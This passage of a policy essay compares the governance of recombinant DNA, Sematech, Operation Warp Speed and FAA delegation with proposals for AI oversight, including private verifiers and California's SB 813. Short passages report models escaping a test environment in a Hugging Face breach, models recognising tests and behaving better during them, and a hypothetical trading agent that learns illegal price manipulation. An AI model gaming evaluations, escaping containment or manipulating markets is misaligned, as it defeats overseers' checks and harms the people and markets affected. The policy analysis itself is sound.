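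The members agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, mainly that every P3 experiment should also use an EK2 host. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who supported the research, thought this stricter than necessary. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Daniel Hayes, by then the board's chairman, replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, which would loosen the rules without changing their wording. Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, both praised the board's work.

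On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) by 9 votes to 0. Its main provisions were:

- Nobody could do experiments that NIH ranked as more hazardous than P3 with EK2.
- Laboratories had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, watch for escaped bacteria in workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one unaffiliated member of the community, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
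- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
- A violation cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

Harvard could have paid the $200 daily fine indefinitely, so the effective penalty was closure. The rules also made research harder. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. The city's health commissioner was unmoved and thought a lack of safe organisms gave scientists a reason to create them.

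### Outsiders on the national and local committees

The national committee that wrote the NIH guidelines consisted mostly of biomedical researchers. When the government revised the guidelines at the end of 1978, it enlarged the committee to 25 members and opened roughly a third of the seats to people from fields such as law, ethics and public policy. Krimsky, who had recently served on the Cambridge board, joined the committee.

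The same revision changed the local committees that NIH had required at each institution since 1976. At least a fifth of the members, and never fewer than two, now had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Cambridge had asked for an outsider almost two years earlier and had given the city a say in who that person was, whereas NIH let the institution choose. NIH's rule provided only weak representation, because a university could appoint people it expected to be agreeable, and two outsiders on a committee of ten could ask awkward questions but the other members could outvote them.

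### The companies outside the rules

The government enforced the guidelines through research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and merely expected everyone else to follow them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. A university that refused could lose its grants, but this penalty didn't affect companies with no federal money. Congress considered bills that would have covered private work but passed none. Many companies voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH anyway.

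Local governments could regulate companies, but companies could avoid the rules by locating elsewhere. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because its lawyers expected demands for regulation in other places. By contrast, when Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, it chose Cambridge even though an investor had warned it about the city's rules. Its scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred Cambridge, which had already had its dispute over regulation, to neighbouring towns that might still face one.

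Biogen helped revive the rules, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but opposed an annual review of its permit because it did not want to spend millions on a plant that the city could shut the next year. The council's 1981 ordinance replaced that review with an annual inspection. The ordinance mainly targeted private manufacturers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

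The citizens' board met again while the city was negotiating with Biogen, and found that many buildings near the site drained into wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. No committee of biologists had been looking for this problem. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. This is a good argument for including lay members, who helped here because they knew the neighbourhood, whether or not they were wiser than the experts.

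By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that stable local rules helped the industry grow. The rules clearly didn't prevent growth, but two great universities would have attracted companies under almost any rules, and the industry also grew strongly in lightly regulated parts of California. The city's motives also changed. By 1982 Vellucci was privately telling one company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the firm in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes. A local regulator that needs tax revenue can gradually come to serve the industry it regulates, even without bribery.

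Massachusetts' highest court later strengthened the towns' position by holding, in a case about toxic chemicals, that federal legislation did not override stricter local health rules. Congress could still have pre-empted those rules, as the Great American AI Act would pre-empt some state AI laws. A town would have less leverage over AI developers than it had over Biogen, because Biogen wanted to be within a short walk of MIT, while a developer can train a model wherever it finds enough electricity.

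### Wise caution or false alarm

By the late 1970s, some of the scientists behind the 1974 pause had decided that their fears were exaggerated. Researchers had completed more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Specialists in infectious disease had largely agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not settle in a healthy gut or turn into a dangerous germ. NIH substantially relaxed its rules starting at the end of 1978. One interpretation of this history is that biologists frightened the public about a very small risk and then spent years undoing the damage.

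The other reading is that the process worked as planned. The Asilomar statement described its risk ratings as interim, with revisions up or down expected. Scientists contained the experiments first, learned from them, and loosened the rules when the results were reassuring. Fredrickson goes further, arguing that a fair judge of Asilomar must ignore the later absence of harm, since nobody there could have known about it.

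A clean safety record cannot show whether the experiments were harmless or the containment worked, because either would produce the same record. The findings about K-12 are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the ordinary experiments were never very dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about the experiments with deadly germs and toxin genes that scientists at Asilomar wanted to defer. Even so, the national pause delayed some scientists by about seven months, which seems a reasonable wait to learn how dangerous the work was. The case for prolonged restrictions is weaker, and it would have been weaker still if Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a law that NIH could not relax.

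The criticism of what Asilomar left out has held up better. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and called for public participation. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, so the agenda excluded weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. At about that time, the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering for biological weapons.

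Including citizens on the review board did not broaden the debate in Cambridge. Lay members can answer only the question they are given, unless they also have the power to change it. The city had asked its board about public health, and the board put the "philosophical issues" outside its remit. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, complains that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

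### Asking ordinary people about AI

The best-documented attempts to give the public a say over AI have mostly been about how a chatbot should behave, a narrower question than whether a company should train a model or how securely it should test one.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The participants used Polis, a website where people post statements and vote on one another's, to contribute more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into principles and trained a small experimental model on them. The company kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one of the exercise's principles, about respect for people with disabilities.

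Meta's forum on generative AI, also in 2023, put more weight on discussion. Working with Stanford University, it brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a survey, read background material, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and then answered the survey again. Meta treated the results as non-binding advice.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise had a more visible effect. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contentious questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI alone decided what to change, adopting some changes, postponing some and rejecting others.

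Governments have used smaller groups. Belgium chose 60 residents by lot, who met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and gave their recommendations to the government while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. By then, negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act. Civil-society groups helped draft the code of practice that followed, but these organisations have their own positions and are not a sample of the public.

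Taiwan timed its consultation better. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected numbers and recruited about 450 people for online discussions of scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed new duties on advertising platforms. This is the clearest case of a government acting on what a panel wanted, though it concerned the misuse of AI rather than its development.

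None of these groups matched the Cambridge board, whose members sat through 75 hours of testimony, could ask for the laboratory's plans, and reported to a city that could close the laboratory. A participant in Anthropic's exercise, by comparison, cast a few dozen votes on a website.

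## Sematech and Operation Warp Speed: steering by funding and purchase

The National Institutes of Health could enforce its gene-splicing rules only on laboratories that took federal money. Governments can also pay companies to make things that no rule requires. The government specifies the result it wants, such as a better chip-making machine or 100 million doses of vaccine, and companies decide how to achieve it. A company that doesn't like the terms can decline.

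The state can fund the work as it happens, and taxpayers then share the loss if the work fails. Or it can use advance purchase, promising to buy the finished product and paying only when it exists. Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers founded in 1987, relied on the first method. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme of 2020, used both.

### Sematech's members and money

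In the early 1980s Japanese chipmakers rapidly gained market share from American ones, and the Department of Defense began to worry about depending on foreign chips. Fourteen American companies, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by forming Sematech. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the department paid just under half of Sematech's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member had to pay 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers, who made up more than half of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's centre in Texas.

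These terms favoured big companies. A company with $3 billion in chip sales paid 0.5% of that in dues, while one with $50 million paid 2%. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

Sematech first tried to improve manufacturing by doing it jointly. Its aim for 1989, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), was to show that it could reliably make two kinds of memory chip at factory scale, though it was not allowed to sell them. It soon shifted its emphasis to the suppliers that build chipmakers' machines. Spending on projects with them rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes how Sematech agreed on performance targets with the suppliers,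 then signed contracts for machines that met them. These contracts were the closest Sematech came to paying for results, and the industry wrote the specifications.

Three members left Sematech in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing processes for advanced chips to handing cash to equipment companies.

### What Sematech changed

American chipmakers began to recover in the late 1980s, and Sematech got part of the credit. In 1991 auditors from GAO, the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office, interviewed executives from member companies, who all said they had received useful know-how from Sematech. The auditors could not tell whether the equipment makers would sell enough to compete in the world market.

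Irwin and Klenow asked the narrower question of whether membership changed how much a company spent on research. They had two hypotheses. Companies tend to neglect research that their rivals can copy, so spending should rise if Sematech committed its members to doing more of it. Spending should fall if members had been paying for the same experiments separately and could now do them once and share the results.

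Research spending at the members in their sample rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. It rose much more at non-members, from 7.4% to 11.3%, but some of that increase could have come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. To account for this, the economists tracked 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. They compared each company with its own usual level of spending, and adjusted for its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide swings. After these adjustments, membership was associated with research spending that was lower by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year based on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion.

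The result supports the sharing hypothesis but weakens the case for the subsidy. If companies could save $300 million a year by pooling research, they had good reason to do so without $100 million from taxpayers. The stronger argument for public money is that know-how spreads to companies outside the consortium. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *Sematech* that a significant fraction of production knowledge spills over to other firms.

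The $300 million figure is less reliable than it looks. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with the original data in *SEMATECH Revisited*, they could not reproduce many of the published results. One estimated fall of about one percentage point came out at about a hundredth of a point, though they reproduced another, of 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. When they added more companies and years, the estimates still varied widely between versions of the model. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this was not enough to determine whether the subsidy was worthwhile.

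It is even harder to say whether Sematech revived American chipmaking, because other changes could also explain the recovery. The dollar fell sharply around the time Sematech began, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Comparing members with non-members does not isolate Sematech's effect, because the comparison would have shown no effect if Sematech's better machines had helped every American chipmaker equally.

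The best evidence of Sematech's value is that its remaining members kept paying for it after federal funding ended in 1996, and at a higher level than before. This does not show whether it would have started without the government's money.

### Six vaccines and a separate regulator

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 as a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services. Its goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021.

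Nobody knew which vaccine would work, so officials backed six, spread over three technologies:

- Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which instructs human cells to make a protein from the surface of the virus.
- Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a disabled cold virus.
- Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that only the protein method had produced a licensed vaccine. To qualify, a candidate needed promising early data, a realistic chance of entering large trials by November 2020, and a process that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

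Companies normally wait for trial results before starting large-scale production, because doses of a failed vaccine are worthless. Under Warp Speed they began manufacturing during the trials, and in several cases the government bore the risk. They also ran some stages of testing at the same time, but every company collected early safety data from a small group before starting its large trial.

The programme did include some compulsion. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, lets federal agencies move an order to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020 officials had given this priority to 18 supply contracts, and the suppliers' other customers had to wait.

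Even with this funding, a vaccine could not reach the market without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator. For an emergency authorisation, the FDA wanted clear evidence of safety and effectiveness from at least one large trial. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, after trials showed that each was about 95% effective. The regulator was not fully separate from the buyer, because the FDA is part of Health and Human Services. But in April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine, of which the government had ordered 100 million doses, after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. The old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, would have had a stronger motive to delay such a recommendation.

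### How a guaranteed purchase changes the sums

Suppose a company must spend $800 million on trials and production before it knows whether its vaccine works. The vaccine has a 50% chance of working. Even if it works, the company has only a 60% chance of finding buyers, because a rival may arrive first or the outbreak may fade. If the company finds buyers, it earns $2 billion.

With no help, the expected revenue is 50% × 60% × $2 billion, or $600 million. That is $200 million less than the cost, so a company interested only in profit stays out. Now suppose that the government promises to buy the vaccine for $2 billion if it works. The expected revenue rises to $1 billion and the project becomes worthwhile. The government could also make it worthwhile by paying half the costs and promising nothing about purchases:

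| Arrangement | Company's expected return | Company's loss if the vaccine fails | Government's loss if the vaccine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | –$200 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| Guaranteed purchase | +$200 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| Half the costs paid | +$200 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The last two arrangements are equally attractive on average, but a guaranteed purchase suits a company that can survive losing $800 million. A small company might go bankrupt before it had anything to sell.

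In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to sell the US government 100 million doses of its COVID-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), the government would pay nothing until the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses.

Moderna had never brought a product to market. The government awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development, then a $1.2 billion production contract in August for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. The government paid in instalments as Moderna reached agreed milestones, whether or not the vaccine had been authorised. Moderna also qualified for a bonus of $3 a dose by winning authorisation before the end of January 2021.

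Including the development money removes most of the Moderna vaccine's large apparent price advantage. The April award, the August contract and the bonus add up to about $19.55 for each of the first 100 million doses. This somewhat overstates the price, since the development work also served later doses.

The two contracts gave the government very different access. The five companies that took development money let officials into their factories. They also agreed that if they stopped production for business reasons, they would license their know-how to another manufacturer supplying the government. Pfizer accepted neither condition. Paying only for results reduces a government's financial risk, but it leaves officials knowing less about how the company gets them.

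### Spoiled doses and hidden contracts

Janssen and AstraZeneca had separate vaccines and contracts, but both used the contractor Emergent BioSolutions to make the active ingredient for the American market. In early 2021 Emergent's plant in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant to supply the public, so none of that batch reached patients. Congressional investigators later reported that nearly 400 million doses were destroyed because of quality problems at Emergent.

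Officials had diversified the vaccines but left two of them dependent on one supplier. Access to the factories did not prevent the failure either. The clause that let the government transfer production to another manufacturer did not cover quality problems at a company that wanted to continue producing.

Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the government had agreed to. By the end of 2020, about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion committed to vaccine development and manufacturing had gone through "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many federal contracting rules. Officials routed some of the largest agreements through a private company that manages a defence consortium. Journalists and campaigners had to use freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to get copies, many of which had prices or patent terms blacked out. The need for speed may justify flexible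 contracts, but it is a weak reason to keep them secret after they are signed.

Deliveries started slowly too. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver by the end of March. States complained that they often didn't know how many doses were coming.

### The objection that governments pick losers

Economists have long argued that officials are bad at choosing which companies to support, because they are spending other people's money, hear most from the firms with the best lobbyists, and find it hard to admit a mistake. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) cites critics who fear that chip subsidies will go to less efficient firms and start a wasteful race between countries. The paper's partial answer is that some benefits of a subsidy cross borders,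 so subsidies can leave the world as a whole better off.

A well-known failure is Solyndra, a Californian company that made solar panels without polysilicon, an expensive material at the time. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company. Polysilicon prices then collapsed and ordinary panels became much cheaper. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and taxpayers lost most of the money.

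Warp Speed reduced this risk by backing several competitors and judging them all against the same measurable goal. Sanofi, which had a $1.8 billion production award, never won American authorisation for its vaccine, and neither did AstraZeneca. Officials had backed some companies that failed, but the programme did not depend on any one company, and Pfizer and Moderna were delivering vaccines by then.

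This defence works only when the goal is the right one. A supplier can meet every technical target and still fail because the targets left out something its customers cared about. GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, improved its product with Sematech's help, but chipmakers had already committed to Japanese machines, and GCA's owner closed it in 1993.

### The Genesis Mission

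The Department of Energy, which backed Solyndra, now runs the Genesis Mission, the main American attempt to steer AI with public money. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The mission aims to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratory equipment with advanced AI systems, and to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

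The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories do much of the Genesis Mission's work. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as corporate partners. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* describes a consortium of the laboratories, companies and universities. The consortium therefore includes scientists, but the article mentions no role for unions or the general public.

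In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the Genesis Mission's AI capabilities, whereas Warp Speed and its successor committed at least $20 billion in less than a year. Some of the Genesis money may have come at the expense of other science. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the official in charge, has rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme.

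So far the department has mostly announced projects. It made its first selection in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026) and had 297 projects by October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Few of them could have produced a major discovery by the programme's first anniversary. Judging them later may also be difficult, because "research productivity" has no agreed unit. Officials could count papers, patents or experiments, but an AI system can increase all three while adding little to what people know.

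The programme's stated purpose is speed. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page that the department has since updated, refers to securing "technological leadership" and accelerating research. The programme does have some safety elements. One of the consortium's working groups covers model development and validation, and according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said that his teams use powerful AI to attack their own systems and test the defences. This may well protect the government's data, but it does little to make OpenAI or Anthropic contain their models better.

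Gil predicted that progress in fusion or quantum computing would win over people who worry about scaling up AI quickly. Success there would show that AI is useful, which most of them don't doubt. So far, Genesis appears to be paying for speed, with some cybersecurity for its own platform. Warp Speed also paid for speed, but the FDA could still keep a vaccine off the market, while no regulator has that power over the models of Genesis's partners.

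### Can a government buy AI safety?

A purchase contract needs a result that buyer and seller can both recognise. To test a vaccine, researchers give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then compare how many in each group fall ill. AI safety is harder to specify because it includes avoiding harm in situations nobody has tried yet.

Some parts of it are specific enough for a government to buy. A government could offer a fixed sum for a testing environment that hired attackers, using the best available models, fail to break out of in three months. It could pay for monitoring software that catches 99 out of 100 planted violations without overwhelming staff with false alarms. Several companies could compete for each contract, as they did under Warp Speed. Products like these might have helped prevent the Hugging Face breach, though better software would not have changed the decision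 by OpenAI's staff to carry on after an alert.

A contract for a model that reliably stays within its instructions is much harder to write. A developer can train a model to pass whatever test the contract specifies, and a capable model may recognise the test and behave better during it than afterwards, which a virus in a clinical trial cannot do. The buyer could keep the tests secret and change them often, but then the developer would be agreeing to pass tests it could not see, and would probably demand a high price for the risk.

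When nobody can define the result, the state has to fund the research itself, and Sematech is a reasonable model for that. AI companies could lend engineers to a shared laboratory that works on containment and monitoring, with the government paying half. A single company is likely to neglect research that makes every company's models safer, so the case for a subsidy is better than it was for much of Sematech's work.

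Sematech members' own research likely fell, and AI companies might similarly treat a joint laboratory as a replacement for their own safety teams. That would be efficient if the teams were repeating one another's work, but if they were trying different approaches, it would remove the variety that protected Warp Speed when some of its vaccines failed. The government could make its share of the money depend on each company maintaining its own safety budget, a condition that Sematech never imposed.

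Such conditions bind only the companies that want the money. Pfizer could refuse inspectors because it could afford to develop its vaccine without federal help, and an AI company with plenty of private investors and customers could do the same.

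## Private inspectors under public supervision: aircraft certification and California's AI verifiers

A licence binds even companies that don't need public money, but the agency that issues it needs inspectors who understand the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design and has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it uses delegated oversight, in which the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that apply a version of this idea to AI, but with auditors from outside the developer.

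### Boeing's employees as federal inspectors

Congress has allowed this kind of delegation since 1950. For decades the government appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, whom the company paid but who answered to the government. A 2005 rule let the FAA delegate to the company as a whole, which then chose and managed the staff who acted for the FAA. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. About 1,500 of its employees eventually did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

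The practical case for delegation is strong. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than an official who sees it a few times a year. By then, large American airlines had gone a decade with only one passenger killed in an accident, though pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

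The weakness is that the delegates' pay and promotion depend on the company whose design they may have to reject.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those on older 737s and sat further forward, so in some manoeuvres the nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

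In the first design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep nose angle and a strong g-force, and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now set it off, and it could act again after the pilots corrected it.

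By then the FAA was leaving most of the certification work to Boeing. It had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing sent the agency no certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

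In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that at least four delegates knew about this, but the investigators saw no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised MCAS. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

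In September 2020, after an 18-month inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, Boeing's poor assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment of information, and weak supervision by the FAA. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA had both said the aircraft complied with the rules, which the committee took as a sign that the rules were inadequate.

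Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each delegate individually, and supervisors who interfere with delegates face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review new or unusual critical features itself before it can delegate their certification.

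The reform seems to have helped without removing the conflict of interest. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for managers to retaliate against delegates but had not eliminated them. The FAA took back the final certification of each new MAX in 2019 and waited until September 2025 to let Boeing resume part of that work.

Outside inspectors would have been less exposed to pressure from Boeing's managers, as the peer inspectors of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations are at nuclear plants. But they could still have missed the change to MCAS if Boeing had described only the earlier version. This problem may be worse in AI, where developers update their models almost weekly (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). An auditor who examines a model in March may know little about the version customers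 use in June.

### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a much broader kind of delegation called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license and supervise several private regulators to pursue it. Each company would have to choose one regulator but could switch later. The regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods.

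The aim is to combine companies' expertise with authority that only a state has. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that government has a "technical deficit", because it cannot keep up with AI development, while an industry that regulates itself has a "democratic deficit", because it chooses values for everyone else. They therefore think private regulation can work only if the state decides which risks matter, settles who is liable for harm, and grants and revokes the private regulators' licences.

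Their closest precedent is FINRA, a private non-profit that oversees thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is an encouraging example, but it can withstand opposition from almost any one firm it regulates. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a private AI regulator could lose a large part of its income if a single client left.

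*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) raises two other difficulties with regulatory markets: keeping government oversight strong and preventing regulatory capture. Competition between regulators does not necessarily help with capture, because companies could reward the regulator that finds the fewest faults rather than the one that finds them most efficiently.

### Ball's exchange of inspection for legal protection

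Ball's version is voluntary. He wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, is Hadfield's co-author.

Ball's case against a central regulator starts with lobbying. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies, among others. If one agency controlled frontier AI, each group would have a reason to press it for rules that protected their jobs, such as requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, because an agency might disguise them as technical questions.

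Ball also doubts that an agency would have the tools or the money. Government adopts new technology slowly, and supervising AI will probably require using AI. Congress has left the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips short of funds and dependent on old computer systems, even though both parties support the controls. Developers may also be reluctant to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. He does not see hiring as a problem peculiar to government, because he thinks the American and British AI safety institutes have recruited well.

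These are good reasons to worry about a central regulator, but some also apply to his own scheme. It relies on a government commission to license the private bodies, audit them and investigate negligence, and Congress could underfund that commission too. Like the FAA, a commission with few engineers would be supervising people who know much more than its own staff.

The scheme would work as follows:

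1. The commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can choose one of them, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
3. If the developer passes, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model cannot sue it under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body finds that it has not complied.
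5. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that is negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

Revoking a licence removes the legal protection from every developer the body has certified. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's model then causes a disaster. The commission revokes the body's licence, and A loses its protection too. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax body, even a cheap one. But the commission may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, particularly if the body has certified most of the industry. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

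The immunity is the most controversial part. Ball argues that lawsuits suit a general-purpose technology badly because almost any misuse of intelligence is foreseeable. He imagines someone selling water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the apes ever do with that intelligence. The comparison leaves out that a developer can make its product safer by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by monitoring its use. Immunity gives developers less financial reason to take such precautions beyond what the private body requires, and leaves some victims without compensation from the developer.

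The immunity covers only harm caused by customers, so a company remains liable for its own use of a model. Ball wrote in 2025 that if an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and defrauded strangers, OpenAI could and probably should face liability. The Hugging Face breach a year later was a different offence, but it also began when models escaped from a test, so Ball's scheme would not have protected OpenAI from claims over it.

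### The dynamic governance proposal

Carvão and his colleagues at Harvard keep liability as one of the main reasons for developers to behave well. In their "dynamic governance" model, government, companies and civil society write standards together; independent auditors check whether companies meet them; and legislators, agencies and courts decide who pays for harm. Lessons from audits and accidents then feed back into the standards.

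Carvão and colleagues give non-business stakeholders a larger role than Ball does. To limit regulatory capture, they would include consumer advocates and smaller businesses, require meetings between regulators and industry to be disclosed, and make officials wait before taking industry jobs. They compare their auditors to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified the safety of electrical goods for more than a century, though they admit that critics have accused it of conflicts of interest.

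*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank uses an AI agent to trade securities and regulators notice odd price movements. An independent auditor finds that the agent has learned on its own to manipulate prices illegally. It places orders to move the price, trades at the new price, and then cancels the original orders. Regulators, companies and civil-society groups respond with a new standard that requires banks to test for this behaviour.

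The example shows how a standard can improve after a failure. But the audit begins only after the agent has distorted the market, and by then a more dangerous system could have done irreversible harm. The model also depends on a supply of capable auditors, which its designers acknowledge does not yet exist.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 started close to Ball's proposal but moved away from it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a weaker version from May, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. By early 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, and the Office of Senate Floor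 Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source.

The final law has no immunity, presumption or commission. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes a developer's audit under one of the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A company can cite the audit in its defence, and the court decides how much it matters. This is fairer to victims than immunity, but it gives developers a much weaker reason to volunteer for one. A company may even worry that an audit will produce evidence against it.

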